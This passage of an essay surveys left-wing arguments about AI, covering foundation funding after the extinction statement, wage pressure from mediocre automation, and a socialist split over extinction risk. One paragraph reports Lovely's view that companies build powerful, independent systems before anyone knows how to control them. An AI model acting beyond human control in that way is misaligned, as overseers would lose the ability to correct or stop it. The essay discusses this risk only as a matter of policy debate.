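Groups that work on present harms continued to raise money after the extinction statement. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so these decisions may have been made before any change of mood.

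Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would follow many funders over several years and compare those that took up extinction risk with those that didn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

### Who gains when AI replaces workers

Spencer's book is about workers whom the technology industry used and discarded, and the labor argument about AI also starts with who keeps the money. When a company replaces an employee with cheaper software, the software's seller receives part of what used to be the wage. The company's owners keep the rest unless competition makes them pass it on to customers, and the employee loses the wage either way.

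Garrison Lovely describes the extreme case of this in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary of his long article on AI and extinction. He writes that an obedient AGI would be "the worker capitalists dream of", because it would never join a union and would cost only the computing power it used.

Owners can also gain without replacing anyone. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 and her employer can get a mediocre machine translation for almost nothing. He can offer her $40,000 to correct the machine's drafts, and she may have to accept, because every other agency has the same machine.

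Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that this is the real economic purpose of AI. They compare it to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over their markets by being much cheaper and somewhat worse. One licensed therapist might supervise ten chat windows at once. When managers talk about how replaceable everyone is, they are advertising to investors, but their employees hear a threat, which can hold down wages even if the software is bad.

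Layoff figures measure only part of this. A count of the announcements in which companies blame AI for job cuts doesn't show how often that reason is true. A chief executive who has lost customers or hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out graduates who never got an interview, freelancers whose clients stopped calling, and the translator, who still has a job.

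It also doesn't include jobs that AI creates, such as construction work on data centers. But those jobs may be little help to the people who lost theirs, since a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas.

The share of national income paid to workers would be a better test of the labor argument, because it can fall even when people keep their jobs at lower wages. But many things besides AI affect that share, so a fall wouldn't be conclusive either.

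### A split on the left

Socialists who agree about all of this disagree about extinction. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips writes that many on the left dismiss the warnings as "criti-hype". The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The British socialist Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". But Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career on wages and inequality, announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban developing superintelligent AI.

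Phillips accepts that the industry has a long record of hype, including cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse. But he points out that the boy who cried wolf did eventually face a wolf, so past hype doesn't prove that this danger is false. He wants unions and government regulation to address the danger together, and so rejects the claim that trying to prevent extinction has to harm workers' interests.

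Lovely also rejects this idea, but because he thinks the harms have a common cause. The pursuit of profit leads companies both to replace workers and to build more powerful and independent systems before anyone knows how to control them. He argues that a model capable of threatening humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would fight any attempt to switch it off. For him, the important divide is between people who want AI to earn more money and people who want it to be "more human".

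This is a good reply to socialists who take the profit motive as a reason to ignore the warnings. They already believe that companies will poison a river to save money, so it would be odd for them to trust the same companies with superintelligence. But profit is not the only motive for recklessness, since the Soviet Union built huge arsenals of nuclear and biological weapons without any shareholders to satisfy.

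Blix and Glimmer reject the hope that attention will return to workers once critics have exposed the doom narrative as advertising, though they don't defend the warnings either. If all the hype disappeared overnight, they write, hardly any problem would be solved, because employers could still use mediocre AI to cut wages and governments could still use it to pick out people for deportation. They cite the State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel. When the software picks out the wrong student, the others become more afraid to speak, so its mistakes serve the government's purpose. Critics who focus on proving that chatbots are overrated may be neglecting workers as much as people who focus on superintelligence.

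The left-wing magazine Current Affairs takes the companies at their word in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. It also objects to giving "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, whether or not AI brings about extinction. The magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, had said in September that he was still confused about how AI would kill everyone, so evidently one can hold this view without being convinced of the danger. On this view, talk of extinction need not take pressure off the companies, because an executive who says his product might kill everyone has given the public a reason to stop him. If only one company stopped, its rivals would carry on, so stopping them all would take a law that binds every company, such as the ban that Sanders and Casar want.
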